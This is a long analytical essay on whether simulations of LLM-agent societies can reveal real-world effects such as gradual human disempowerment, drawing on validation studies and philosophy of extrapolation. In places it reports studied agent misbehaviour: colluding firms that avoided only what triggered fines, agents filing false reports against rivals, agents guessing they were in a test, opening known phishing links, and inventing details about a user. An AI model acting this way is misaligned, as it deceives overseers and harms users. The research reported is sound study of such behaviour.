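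The best-known attempt to copy individuals is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), in which Park, Zou and colleagues built agents of 1,052 real Americans from two-hour interviews with each. The program puts a person's interview transcript in the prompt, and the LLM answers as that person. The researchers compared the agents with the real participants on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, and on personality traits and behaviour in economic games.

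The agents reproduced the survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. This score is the agents' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency, so if people repeat 80% of their answers and their agents match 68%, the score is 68/80, or 85%. Agents given only a person's demographic details scored about 70%, so the interview added roughly 15 points. Other detailed information may work about as well as interviews, because a summary of the study gives 83% for agents built on interviews, 82% for those built on survey answers and 86% for those built on both.

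These numbers are good, but they cover only questionnaire answers and performance in set tasks. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of personalities, treats them as the strongest available evidence on this kind of likeness, but notes that they don't measure live interaction or changes over time. Each agent also answered alone. In their policy brief, Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, the researchers write that current designs still need work before anyone can rely on them.

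Agents in most toy societies are based on much less information than a two-hour interview. Smallville's characters are invented, so there are no real people whose answers they could be checked against. Agents given only a real person's demographic profile score about 70%, but nobody knows how agents with invented profiles would score.

### Predicting experiments and populations

A second line of work asks LLMs to predict how a group of people will respond to something. The largest test that Anthis and colleagues found is by Hewitt and colleagues in 2024. It covered 70 preregistered experiments on representative samples of Americans, meaning that the experimenters had fixed their plans before collecting data. For each experiment, the LLM predicted the average treatment effect, which is how far a message or other intervention shifted people's answers on average. After adjustment for measurement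 error, the results were:

| Predictor | Adjusted score |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 91% |
| Laypeople (online crowdworkers) | 84% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82% |
| Two versions of GPT-3 | 25% and −9% |

Anthis and colleagues describe these scores as the share of variation predicted, but a share can't be negative, and they also call the measure an adjusted correlation. If it is a correlation, GPT-4's 0.91 still corresponds to an impressive 83% or so of the variation (0.91 squared), and the laypeople's 0.84 to about 71%. Where Hewitt and colleagues had expert forecasts, the experts did about as well as GPT-4.

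However, Hewitt and colleagues prompted the model to predict how people would respond, whereas an agent in a simulated town has to act as one of the people. Anthis and colleagues think that forecasting prompts may increasingly work better than role-play, as developers train models harder to be helpful assistants. So this result is little evidence that a town of role-playing agents would behave like a real one. The predictions were also substantially less accurate for subgroups than for the whole population. Hewitt and colleagues did not report how well GPT-4 predicted the effects that human predictors got wrong, which is where a simulation would add most.

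The newest test, *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), uses a specially trained model that runs on a laptop and needs no interviews or individual records. The model had to predict the direction of differences between groups of Europeans in 400 opinion survey results. Predicting no difference counted as half right, so a model that always did so would score 50%. The specially trained model scored 84.3%. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, given a few examples in the prompt, scored 82.9% and 80.9%, and an ordinary statistical model based on demographics scored 76.8%.

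They also measured total variation distance, the share of respondents who would have to switch answers to make the simulated and real results match. On unseen questions from the kinds of surveys it had trained on, the model's distance was 0.0449. The statistical model reached 0.0509, and the national figure, which ignores differences between groups, reached 0.0556. The trained model thus improved on the national figure by about one answer in a hundred. On the developers' test of new questions, the two Claude models came closer to the real answers, at 0.0369 and 0.0331 against the trained model's 0.0468, so the special training didn't help there.

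This tests whether a model can predict how groups of Europeans answer surveys, and a simple statistical model can already predict most of that. It does not test digital twins in the strict sense, which are models of particular people. Researchers have nevertheless started to use simulated people to study policy. In *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), simulated adults with different levels of skill judge Canada's national AI strategy. According to the paper, the descriptions given to such agents may explain only a limited share of how people's judgements differ.

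### What stand-ins get wrong

Anthis and colleagues list five problems with using LLMs as substitutes for people. Two of them bear directly on whether simulated citizens would resist losing influence.

The first is a lack of diversity. In the 11–20 game, two players each ask for a number of points between 11 and 20 and receive that many. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. So 19 beats 20, 18 beats 19, and how low a player goes depends on how many steps ahead they expect the other to think. People choose many different numbers, with a median of 17. In a 2024 study by Gao and colleagues, the LLMs almost always chose 19 or 20.

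This kind of narrowing can leave the average unchanged, but collective action often starts with unusual people. A strike can grow from a handful of workers if a few will strike whatever happens, some others will join once a few are out, and the rest will follow a crowd. If every worker had the median worker's caution, nobody would go first, even though the average willingness to strike could be the same.

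The second problem is that developers train LLMs to please their users. Anthis and colleagues suggest this may be why GPT-4 is more trusting than people in trust experiments, and why a simple instruction such as "you need to trust the other player" changes its behaviour but not people's. Agents that represent human workers might therefore accept falling wages that real workers would not.

The errors don't all run in the same direction, though. In one study reviewed in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), agents on a simulated Reddit followed an early like or dislike more readily than people do. Agents that copy each other this easily could also join a protest faster than people would. So researchers can't correct the result of a simulated labour dispute by assuming that real people are, say, a bit more stubborn.

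The other three problems are systematic errors about particular groups, output that looks human but comes from mechanisms that aren't, and failure in unfamiliar situations. Anthis and colleagues consider all five tractable. They point out that most studies use only a few of the available techniques. The improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 in the table above suggests that general progress helps too. Binz and colleagues trained a model on data from 160 experiments with human subjects, and it outperformed existing cognitive models. For now, Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations for pilot studies and for exploring ideas, where a wrong answer does little harm. They class large policy changes among the most difficult applications.

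### Whether anyone checks the societies

Most of this evidence concerns one respondent at a time, whereas agents in a simulated society interact. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed how researchers had checked simulations with interacting agents against reality. They searched a bibliographic database in March 2025 and found 209 papers. After screening these and following up references, they kept 35 that used several interacting LLM agents to reproduce human behaviour. They left out Park, Zou and colleagues' 1,052 agents because those agents don't affect one another, so the best evidence for agents as stand-ins for people hardly overlaps with the evidence on simulated societies.

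Of the 35 papers, 22 used subjective checks as their main method, including 15 that used no other method. Typically, the researchers or paid raters judged whether the behaviour looked believable, though sometimes an LLM did. Twelve papers used comparison with human data as a main method. Close comparisons showed that the agents were less human than they had looked. For instance, they wrote longer and more polite messages than people do.

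Larooij and Törnberg argue that even the careful comparisons often test the wrong thing. They use the standard of operational validity, meaning that a model should be accurate enough for its intended purpose. In a simulation built to study a social network's algorithm, the agents should react to and share posts the way users do, but it hardly matters whether their own posts read like human ones. A simulation of disempowerment would need a check on whether simulated workers leave, organise or accept a pay cut about as often as real workers in a comparable firm. Neither of the two simulated towns included such a check, and Emergence World was not designed as a copy of any human town.

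They also write that most of the studies ran their simulation only once, and that none did the necessary sensitivity analysis, a systematic check of how far the results depend on the settings. The second claim is slightly too strong, because their own review describes a few studies that varied prompts or personalities. They acknowledge that one person did all the coding. Neither the overstatement nor the single coder affects the main finding much. Methods may have improved since March 2025. Regmi and colleagues' matched runs are a good example of a more careful design, but they compared simulated runs with each other rather than with the real Pokhara.

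Larooij and Törnberg's published version, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, raises a problem that matters more here than any of these counts. In a situation with little or no historical precedent, it is hard to tell whether odd behaviour by the agents reflects the unfamiliar setting or just the model's tendency to make things up. No society has yet run without human labour, so there are no human data to check an answer against. Anthis and colleagues may well be right that imitation will keep getting better, and they already have decent evidence on survey answers. But better imitation of how people have behaved so far doesn't settle how they would behave once nobody needs their work.

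### Agents studied as themselves

Treating the agents as representing AI systems avoids these problems. The agents in Emergence AI's follow-up that recognised a phishing campaign and then opened the links anyway were themselves LLM agents. A company's purchasing agent might run on the same model and receive a similar message, so the simulated event and the real one are the same kind of event. In Guala's terms, this is an experiment.

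Some researchers have made their setups even less artificial. In AI Village, a project that sets agents real tasks such as raising funds, the agents have their own Google and GitHub accounts, where they leave notes for later versions of themselves. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* warns that if one agent writes something false in such notes, others can pick it up, document it again and base decisions on it. This risk doesn't depend on assumptions about human psychology, and companies that let several agents share a memory have reason to care about it today.

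But "LLM agents" covers many different systems, and an experiment mainly shows how one version of a model behaves. The OpenAI and Claude towns both turned out differently in Emergence AI's second round, which used newer models, and Regmi and colleagues got a different economy by changing the model. Gradual disempowerment would take years, and by then nobody will be using any of these versions.

The prompt matters about as much. Altera ran villages of 30 Minecraft agents and let them find their own occupations, but one sentence about the village's purpose largely determined which occupations appeared. According to Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), scouts and strategists appeared when the common goal was military defence, and curators and collectors appeared when it was culture and art. When the researchers removed the component that lets agents infer one another's goals, the division of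 labour became unstable.

Prompts also make it harder to tell whether the agents represent people or AI systems. Emergence World's agents play townspeople with a job, a home and sometimes a partner. An LLM that plays a jealous neighbour partly represents a person, even if the researcher only wants to learn about the LLM. The same model could behave quite differently if told to process invoices for a bank, a case the simulated towns don't include.

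The tools given to agents also limit what a simulation can show. Researchers can test whether an agent will use an arson tool, but a bank's agent won't have one. It may have access to payments, and misuse of that access would look quite different. Agents may also behave differently when they can tell they are in a study. Huxiu reports a 2026 audit in which models guessed a simulation's purpose in 65.2% of tests.

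A finding like this should therefore name its model, prompt and tools, as in "ten copies of Grok 4.1 Fast, with these roles, were all dead in four days". It can be stated more generally if other versions behave the same way. The second Grok town ended similarly, which is mild evidence that the cause is something Grok models share, but both towns had the same ten characters, which could also explain the result.

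### A village with people in it

Using real people is one way to avoid the weakness of stand-ins. Researchers have done this in controlled settings, testing one task at a time. For example, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts statements on behalf of a group, and the more than 5,700 people who took part preferred its statements to those of human mediators. In June 2026, the organisation Edge City and the Cosmos Institute, a non-profit that supports AI projects, tried something closer to a society. They offered personal AI agents to the residents of Edge Esmeralda, a month-long temporary village in Healdsburg, California.

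Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* is the organisers' account of a village with 239 agents. Each agent could read the calendar, sign its owner up for events, remember what the owner cared about and negotiate with other agents. Owners sent them 4,866 messages over the month, about 20 per agent. At first, the messages were mostly about practical matters such as where dinner was.

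The agents also arranged introductions. Residents gave their agents 505 wishes, from finding a co-founder to finding a new home for an 85-pound dog. Software from Index Network, one of the partners, found 9,688 possible connections. The agents then negotiated in pairs, asking questions and demanding evidence. They often gave up, and 82% of the 11,593 sessions ended within two exchanges. The agents put 572 suggestions to people, who accepted 147 (about 26%), meaning that the two people started chatting. A summary line in Huxiu's article reports 147 meetings in person, which is more than the organisers claim.

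The median negotiation behind an accepted connection lasted 4.9 seconds, but the median time from the discovery of a match until both people had said yes was 20 hours. Simulated towns have no such delay, because everyone in them answers at the speed of a model. The delay also matters when agents are the only object of study, because an agent can close a deal with other agents within seconds but has to wait for a person, who may never answer.

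Residents also did things the organisers hadn't planned for. Without being prompted, about 20 wrote rules for how their agents should negotiate. Others built games, a public forum and a shared virtual world. One person found that an agent had invented details about them. Some residents had too many promising introductions, and one heard from four or five people after a single talk. Each agent was only trying to help its owner, but together they used up the village's shared credits.

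The part closest to disempowerment was a voting experiment. Residents created 82 AI personas, which divided up a $10,000 community fund, and the residents never confirmed the final allocation. One owner said their persona had voted much as they would have, and another corrected a vote. The organisers worry that a person could get more representation this way while reading fewer proposals, hearing fewer opposing arguments and taking less responsibility for the outcome. This is similar to the concern Kulveit and colleagues raise, but the organisers did not measure whether it happened.

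Their evidence is thin in other ways too. They ran the project and want funding for the next one, and Index Network both built the matching system and supplied the figures on it. The residents chose to spend weeks at a technology-minded village that, the organisers say, attracts unusually many people who build things. Before the village opened, Edge Esmeralda (2026) promised to register hypotheses in advance and predicted, for example, that people with active agents would make more loose acquaintances than people with dormant ones. The organisers' account gives totals for everybody and doesn't make that comparison, so it can't show whether the agents led to more friendships than a noticeboard would have. Next time, the organisers hope to compare activities led by people, activities led by agents with human approval, and a mixture.

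### Refusing, organising, suing, voting and leaving

The people in the village could do several things that no experiment has shown simulated people doing the way real people do. Some of these are among the means of explicit influence, such as voting and striking, that Kulveit and colleagues expect to weaken. If the inhabitants of a simulation never had these in a realistic form, they will appear powerless whether or not the hypothesis is true.

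Refusing was the most common of these. Residents did not take up 425 of the 572 introductions, and they needed no special tool to ignore one. LLM agents also refuse things, but partly because developers train them to decline harmful requests. It is unknown whether agents standing in for people turn down a bad job or an unfair price about as often as people would.

Agents can clearly organise in some sense. The vow of silence in the second Claude town looks a bit like a strike. But human strikers have to weigh lost wages, rent, and colleagues who will remember who crossed the picket line, while a model with a persona has only descriptions of these things.

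The agents in Emergence World could vote on rules and neighbours, but not on whether Emergence AI should run the town or which model should run the agents. Real voters can replace the government that decides how firms may use AI, and politicians know this before any election. The agents could file a complaint at the police station, but could not take Emergence AI to court. Customers can sue a firm that uses AI to refuse loans or set rents, so the firm may change what its system does before anyone sues.

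Residents of the Californian village, who came for a few days to a few weeks, could also stop using their agent or go home whenever they liked. An employer or town that treats people badly tends to lose them, which gives some protection even to those who stay. In Emergence World, an agent could leave only by dying or being deleted by a vote.

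## When a result carries over from a model to the world

Every simulated town leaves out some of what people have in real ones, so any conclusion about a real economy or state requires extrapolation. Toxicologists also extrapolate when they test a substance on rats to judge its risk to humans, as do economists when they try a policy in one district and recommend it to another. Philosophers and statisticians have studied what justifies these inferences, and much of their work applies directly to simulated societies of AI agents.

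### Internal, construct and external validity

Under a definition that Reiss (2017) quotes, a result is internally valid if what the experimenter identifies as a cause of an effect really was a cause of it in that experiment. For example, Akkil and colleagues credited better-behaved neighbours with the fall in violations among the Grok agents in the mixed town, but those agents' roles had also changed, so the internal validity of this explanation is doubtful.

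Construct validity is whether a measure captures what it is named for. Altera's count of converts to Pastafarianism included any agent that said "Spaghetti Monster", so it may better measure how many agents talked about the religion than how many adopted it.

External validity is whether the result also holds in other places that matter. Regmi and colleagues set the number of tourists in simulated Pokhara and accounted for every rupee, so it is fairly safe to conclude that extra tourists there raised revenue and left wages flat. More runs of the simulation would not show whether wages in the real Lakeside stay flat in a good season.

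### Models as credible worlds

In *Credible Worlds*, the economist Robert Sugden (2000) asked how very unrealistic models can teach anyone about real economies. One of his examples is Schelling's segregation model, in which readers scatter dimes and pennies over an 8-by-8 grid, leave some squares empty, and choose a rule such as "a coin is content if at least a third of its neighbours are the same kind". Each discontented coin moves to the nearest empty square where it would be content, until every coin is content. The coins end up in sharply separated clusters even when the rule is mild. Sugden tried this on a computer and got the same result.

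This is a fact about coins, but Schelling wanted to persuade his readers of something about American cities. Sugden argues that logic alone can't justify the step from one to the other, and that the reader has to make an inductive leap. He compares it to seeing segregated housing in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit and expecting it in Cleveland too. If real cities can serve as models of each other, he sees no reason why an imaginary city can't be a model too.

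A model's result is easier to apply to the world when the outcome already exists. American cities are segregated, and many people have at least mild preferences about their neighbours, so Schelling's model offers an explanation of something anyone can observe. Sugden distinguishes this from prediction, where the cause operates in the real world and the model is the reason to expect the outcome. Gradual disempowerment is a prediction, but AI has not yet replaced most human labour, so neither the full cause nor the outcome exists to compare with a simulation.

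Sugden thinks robustness, meaning that a result survives changes to the model, isn't enough to justify carrying the result over to the world. Schelling's clusters would probably form on triangles or hexagons as well as squares, but this only shows that the result holds in many models. He thinks the model must also be credible, as a realistic novel is. Its assumptions should fit together and agree with what people know about causes in the real world, so that the reader can imagine the model world being real. A novelist can choose to make a middle-aged Englishman 48 and have him live in Ipswich, but can't have him act out of character. Sugden admits that he can offer only a few criteria for credibility.

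Simulated Pokhara meets this standard only in part. It has a real street map and realistic menus, and its accounts balance. But unlike in any actual town, most of the businesses that traded probably had no owner who could make decisions, and workers could almost never start a conversation.

Readers can also follow the moves of Schelling's coins and see why the clusters form, but nobody can follow an LLM's choices in this way. When Regmi and colleagues replaced the model behind their agents, every outcome they compared changed, so it is hard to treat any one version of their simulated town as credible.

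### Supporting conditions

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, separates three claims that people often confuse: "it works somewhere", "it works in general" and "it will work for us". A well-run experiment can establish only that something works somewhere. To conclude that it will work for us, we also need evidence about our own situation.

Her main example is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which fed children and taught their mothers about nutrition. Malnutrition fell, and the World Bank's evaluators credited this and other nutrition programmes with half to three-quarters of the decline. Bangladesh then copied the programme. An assessment by Save the Children UK found that, after six years, malnutrition was as common in areas with the programme as in areas without it, although carers in the programme areas knew more about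 feeding children.

Families in Bangladesh often gave the child the project's food instead of the usual meal, which then went to someone else. Men did the shopping in rural areas, and in households with a mother-in-law, she was in charge of the women's work. The programme taught mothers in both countries, but in Bangladesh many of them didn't decide what their children ate.

Cartwright argues that the same principle probably held in India and Bangladesh: a child eats better if it gets extra food and if whoever controls its meals knows about nutrition and puts the child first. In Tamil Nadu, the programme's food was extra and the mothers it taught controlled their children's meals. In Bangladesh this was often not so, and the same activities therefore amounted to a different treatment. She doesn't blame a shortage of resources, because the programme supplied food along with the lessons.

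A cause can also fail because it lacks other conditions that it needs before it can act, which Cartwright calls support factors. Lessons for mothers, for instance, can't help a family that has no food. She writes the outcome Y for a person u as:

Y(u) = a(u) + b(u)X(u) + W(u)

X is what someone changes, such as the amount of nutrition advice. W stands for other causes that simply add to the outcome, Y, and a is a starting level. The important term, b, is how much a change in X alters Y for a given person, which depends on that person's support factors. In a randomised experiment, a and W cancel out on average when the researchers subtract one group's outcome from the other's, leaving the average of b multiplied by the change in X. So the experiment measures the average of b among the people in it. Cartwright argues that the average in the target will match this only by accident unless the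 target has the same mix of support factors.

Missing support factors can lead a study to understate an effect elsewhere as well as overstate it. The designer of Progresa, a Mexican programme that pays mothers who take their children to clinics and send them to school, has said that some countries want to copy it but lack the clinics it needs to succeed. In the simulated Pokhara, by contrast, the agents had little to buy except food, so a cash gift that they hardly spent could still work well in a real town with more shops.

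In *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013), Cartwright argues that expecting a policy to work in a new place requires evidence for two facts. The policy must be able to play the same causal role in both places, and at least some people in the new place must have a complete set of the support factors it needs. The second fact is easier to establish than overall similarity, because a country can differ from a simulated town in many ways and still have the few features the policy needs.

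### The extrapolator's circle

Checking for these features means studying the target, but researchers use a model because the target is hard to study. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. To extrapolate, we would have to know that model and target are alike "without already knowing the causal relationship in the target" (Steel, *Across the Boundaries*, quoted in Trott, *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*), because anyone who knew that relationship wouldn't need the model.

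Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the steps by which the cause produces its effect in the model. They then compare the model with the target only at steps where the two are likely to differ and where a difference would change the result. Comparing late steps is especially useful because differences at earlier steps often show up there.

His example is the aflatoxins, poisons from mould that cause liver cancer in rats but did not do so in mice. Researchers could not ethically feed them to people to find out which animal people resemble, so they compared how the three species break the poisons down. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second, mice made the poisons harmless very effectively, while rats and people did not. Human cells in the laboratory also developed the same kind of mutation as the livers of exposed rats. The researchers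 could therefore conclude, without a human trial, that rats were the better model.

The same method could be tried on Pokhara. The chain there is that more tourists bring in more revenue, owners respond by raising wages or hiring more staff, and workers earn more. The owners' decision is the most doubtful step, because agents hardly ever set a price or a wage. A researcher could ask café owners in the real Lakeside whether they pay more in high season. But the method is still circular here, because the owners' answers would nearly settle the whole question and the simulation would have added little.

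*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi 2019) explains why aflatoxin was a favourable example. People had already been exposed to it, and exposed populations had more liver cancer. They also had more hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too, so researchers still had to work out which was responsible. When nobody has tried a policy in the target, researchers can observe neither the cause nor the effect there. Khosrowi argues that Steel's method is of little help here if researchers rely on the statistical data that economists prefer, and suggests that they may also need qualitative evidence.

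So far, researchers can compare simulated and real societies on only some early steps of gradual disempowerment, such as whether employers replace staff when AI becomes cheaper. They can't yet compare how a government behaves once it no longer needs its citizens' taxes, except with imperfect cases like oil states.

*How to Move across the Boundaries?* (陳, 2015) reports that Steel has also criticized Cartwright's approach as only simple induction, which means assuming that a result carries over unless there is a known reason why it wouldn't. That criticism doesn't fit Cartwright's 2012 lecture, which argues explicitly against simple induction.

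### The transport formula

In *External Validity* (2014), the computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim point out that researchers usually list threats to external validity without saying which assumptions would make an inference legitimate. They suspect this is because "threats are safer to cite than assumptions". They instead state the assumptions and derive what follows.

Their first example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If the effect depends on age, the overall Los Angeles result will be wrong for New York. Pearl and Bareinboim correct it with what they call a transport formula:

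P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

- x is the treatment, y is the outcome, and z is a characteristic on which the effect depends, in this case age group.
- do(x) means that someone sets the treatment to x, as in an experiment, rather than just observing who happened to get it.
- P is a probability in the population of the experiment, and P* is a probability in the target.
- P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of outcome y for people in group z when the experimenter sets the treatment to x.
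- P*(z) is the share of the target population that belongs to group z.
- Σ_z means that one adds up the results for all the groups.

The formula weights the Los Angeles result for each age group by the number of people of that age in New York, so it requires a census of New York but no experiment there. It assumes that people of the same age respond to the treatment in the same way in both cities. It also requires a Los Angeles result for every age group in New York.

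The same weighting works for average effects, and an example with invented numbers shows how much it can matter. Suppose automation cuts people's share of all spending by 5 percentage points where the state redistributes income and by 40 points where it doesn't. Researchers simulate many towns, half of them with redistribution, and want to apply the result to a country where redistribution covers 90% of people.

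| Invented example | Fall in people's share | Weight in simulated towns | Weight in the country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With redistribution | 5 points | 50% | 90% |
| Without redistribution | 40 points | 50% | 10% |
| Average fall | | 22.5 points | 8.5 points |

The simulated average is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 40 = 22.5 points, and the country's average is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 40 = 8.5 points. Applying the simulated average directly to the country would overestimate the loss by a factor of more than 2.5, even though every simulation was correct.

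Now suppose that no simulated town had redistribution. The researchers know the 40-point fall but have no figure for the other 90% of the country, so they can't use the formula. Running the same towns 10,000 more times would only make the 40-point estimate more precise. If they assume that redistribution neither increases the loss nor turns it into a gain, they can say only that the national fall is between 4 and 40 points, a range too wide to be of much use.

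The formula can also fail when researchers have all the numbers it needs. Pearl and Bareinboim give an example that uses language skill in place of age, where skill only reflects age and has no effect of its own. If New Yorkers learn the language younger than people in another city with the same age mix, the two cities will have different levels of skill, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. A researcher who used national wealth in place of redistribution could make the same mistake, because equally rich countries redistribute very different amounts.

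A more serious problem for this topic is that the treatment may change z. The formula weights each group by its current share of the target population. If the treatment changes those shares, Pearl and Bareinboim explain, the weights must be the shares after the treatment. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that profit from automation to spend some of the profit on influencing policy. If this reduced coverage in the invented country from 90% to 50%, the loss would be 22.5 points instead of 8.5, and a survey taken before the treatment would not show the change.

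Something similar happened in a Malaysian village, in a case Trott retells from Steel, who took it from the anthropologist James Scott. A government irrigation project let farmers grow two rice crops a year, and rich and poor villagers both gained at first. But two crops required a quick harvest, and landowners found it better to rent combine harvesters than to hire labourers. The poorest villagers lost wages. Wealthy farmers had also given feasts, harvest bonuses and lenient tenancies, partly to make sure of having workers, and the new system undermined these customs too. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear for whole societies, although it is one village and the labourers could presumably still look for work elsewhere.

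### Features that are absent, scaled down or distorted

In the version of the example without redistribution, the model lacked a feature of the target. A model can also include a feature but scale it down, as when ten agents represent millions of people, or distort it, so that it has the same name but works differently.

A feature that is absent from a simulation is harder to correct for than one that is distorted or scaled down. Researchers can compare a distorted feature with the real one and change it. If a feature is scaled down, they can run the simulation at several sizes and look for a trend. An absent feature produces no data, and researchers may not even know whether it would make the effect larger or smaller. They can add it to the next version, but they have to write its rules, and the result will depend partly on those rules. Law, capital and real stakes are the absent features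 that matter most for disempowerment.

Khosrowi's account helps explain why reweighting can't repair this. He says that two populations can differ in how common a feature is, how strongly it affects the outcome, and whether it is connected to the outcome at all. Reweighting corrects only for the first. In his example, extra tutoring makes schooling more effective in one place but lowers marks in another, because classmates there look down on the pupils who get it. Counting the tutored pupils in the second place doesn't correct the mistaken assumption that tutoring helps there.

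The problem in Bangladesh was distortion, because a mother there was not the person who decided what her child ate. Income in Emergence World is distorted in a similar way. The agents vote on one another's grants, so an agent's income depends on its neighbours' approval, whereas a worker's wage depends largely on whether an employer needs the work. A study of how automation reduces wages therefore can't treat the agents' credits as wages, even though both are earned income.

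Multiplying a small town's result gives the country's result only if the outcome grows in proportion to the population. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one worker in 1,000 will go on strike whatever anyone else does, and that others will follow once someone has started. A town of ten workers has about a 1% chance of including such a person. A researcher could run this town 50 times and still have a 60% chance of never seeing a strike, and might conclude that workers accept whatever happens to them. A city with a million workers would have about 1,000 people ready to start a strike, so multiplying the result from a town with no strikes would miss the city's strikes entirely.

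Some things can also happen in a small population that almost never happen in a large one. Mira, the Emergence World agent, reportedly cast the deciding vote for her own removal, but hardly any voter decides a national election. Ten agents form only 45 pairs, so each can remember who stole from whom, and a bad reputation may be enough to discourage theft. A million people form about 500 billion pairs, most of them strangers, so they need police, courts or credit records to do the same job. A ten-agent town might therefore work well without institutions that a country needs, or collapse because of one agent who would have little effect on a country.

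Larger simulations help only if the added agents differ from one another, since a thousand equally cautious agents would still include none willing to strike first. A steady trend from 10 to 1,000 agents also might not continue to 10 million, because the outcome could change abruptly at a size larger than researchers can simulate.

### The objection that every model omits things

A defender of toy agent societies could reply that if omissions were enough to disqualify a model, nobody could learn anything from any model, because all of them leave things out. Schelling's has no rents, schools or estate agents. Cartwright makes a related complaint about a housing experiment called Moving to Opportunity. Its researchers warned that the results applied only to similar families, and listed many criteria for similarity, such as living in high-rise public housing in the mid-1990s. Cartwright calls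 the list a potpourri, because it seems to include whatever they could think of rather than the factors the treatment needs.

An omitted feature distorts a simulation's result if it interacts with the cause, meaning that it changes the size of the cause's effect. Suppose that in a town without benefits, automation reduces people's share of spending from 70% to 30%. If a flat benefit adds 20 points both before and after automation, their share falls from 90% to 50%, the same 40-point loss. In Cartwright's equation, the benefit belongs in W and cancels out, so a simulation without it still gets the effect right. But if the benefit goes only to people who lost their jobs to automation, people's share might fall only from 70% to 65%, a loss of 5 points. A simulation without the benefit would then overstate the loss by a factor of eight.

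Williams, in *External validity and policy adaptation from impact evaluation to policy design*, similarly argues that policies fail to carry over when the steps by which they are meant to work interact with some feature of the new setting. Sugden's test for models is similar: find out which assumptions the result depends on. Schelling's result probably doesn't depend on the shape of his grid, so it doesn't matter that real cities aren't laid out like chessboards.

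This test covers only the size of an effect. Someone who wants to know whether people could still afford food after automation needs the final level, which is 50% rather than 30% in the example with the flat benefit. An omission can therefore be harmless for estimating the effect but serious for estimating the final level.

Deciding which factors interact also takes outside knowledge. The researcher who identified the mother-in-law problem in Bangladesh did so by reading anthropological literature. For disempowerment, the argument itself gives some guidance. Kulveit and colleagues claim that people have influence largely because others need their work. Anything that gives people income or power for another reason, such as owning shares in firms that use AI, should therefore change how much they lose when their work is no longer needed.

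## Law, capital and real stakes

If AI takes over most paid work, what people keep will depend on what they own and on whether anyone still protects it. Simulated towns mostly lack courts and capital, and their inhabitants have little to lose. Each gap can make a simulation show too much or too little disempowerment, depending on what its designers use instead.

### Rules in the prompt and rules with consequences

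Law matters to the disempowerment argument because it protects people's property and votes and gives them a way to slow the change, for instance by taxing AI profits or limiting what firms may automate. It has also always needed people to carry it out, so a government that wants to seize homes has to find officers willing to do it.

In a simulation, a rule is often just a sentence in the agents' prompts, which an LLM can ignore. Other rules are part of the software, and no agent can break them. For example, Emergence World enforced its voting threshold in software but stated its ban on theft only in words. Real law differs from both because people can break it, but a court that isn't a party to the dispute then decides whether they did and what the penalty is.

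In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference enforcement makes. Two simulated firms, each run by an LLM, repeatedly choose how much of several products to make, and prices fall as total output rises. The firms can collude without communicating by specialising in different products. The researchers ran the simulation 90 times under each of three conditions, with six pairings of models.

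| Condition | Runs with severe collusion |
| --- | --- |
| No rule | 50.0% |
| A written ban on collusion in the prompt | 44.4% |
| A program that monitors the market, warns and fines | 5.6% |

The fines took between 35% and 100% of a firm's profit for the round, and the program could also suspend a firm from the market. It imposed 427 fines and 12 suspensions over the 90 runs. The written ban had little effect on average, and two GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more under the ban than without it.

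The program checked for market concentration and specialisation, the same signs the researchers used to measure collusion. So the result shows that the firms avoided whatever triggered a fine, and firms that colluded in another way would have been neither fined nor counted as colluding. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds. Still, the gap between 44.4% and 5.6% is large and suggests that a town whose laws exist only in the prompt exaggerates the harm its agents would do under real enforcement.

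Agents that write their own laws may also assume that someone else will enforce them. In *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026), groups of six agents proposed and voted on rules in three games. One was a public goods game, in which each agent chose how much of its money to put into a shared pool. The program multiplied the pool by 1.5 and divided it equally, so the group does best if everyone contributes, but each agent does better by keeping its own money. Agents could also pay one token to take three from another agent.

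In 30 runs, no group adopted a rule telling its members to spend their own tokens on punishment. According to the paper's table, 29 of the 30 adopted other penalties, such as an automatic deduction from anyone who contributed too little, but according to its text only about half did. No program made these deductions, so each agent read the rule and decided whether to comply.

The agents wrote penalties into nearly every constitution, which seems at odds with Niranjani and colleagues' conclusion that self-governing groups are reluctant to punish their own members. The agents may instead have written the kind of law that people write in countries with a tax office, without noticing that their world didn't have one.

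### Enforcement by the agents themselves

Some designers let the agents police each other, which makes enforcement part of the competition. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, mixed ordinary agents with agents whose models they had trained on bad medical advice and insecure code. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and the system immediately removed the reported agent. In a simulated advertising market and a competition between chatbots, the agents trained on bad data filed false reports against their rivals. The system removed well-behaved agents almost as fast as the others.

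In a fishing simulation, by contrast, agents that overfished harmed everyone, and the badly trained agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt also designed a better system that tracks how reliable each agent's reports have been and penalises repeated false ones more heavily. It removed half as many well-behaved agents and was equally successful against bad ones.

LLM agents may also punish the wrong members. When people play a public goods game, the option to punish raises contributions by roughly twelve tokens in the final round. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports no such pattern among LLM agents. At three of the five model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, punished low contributors more, but the results did not change steadily with size, so it is hard to infer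 a trend.

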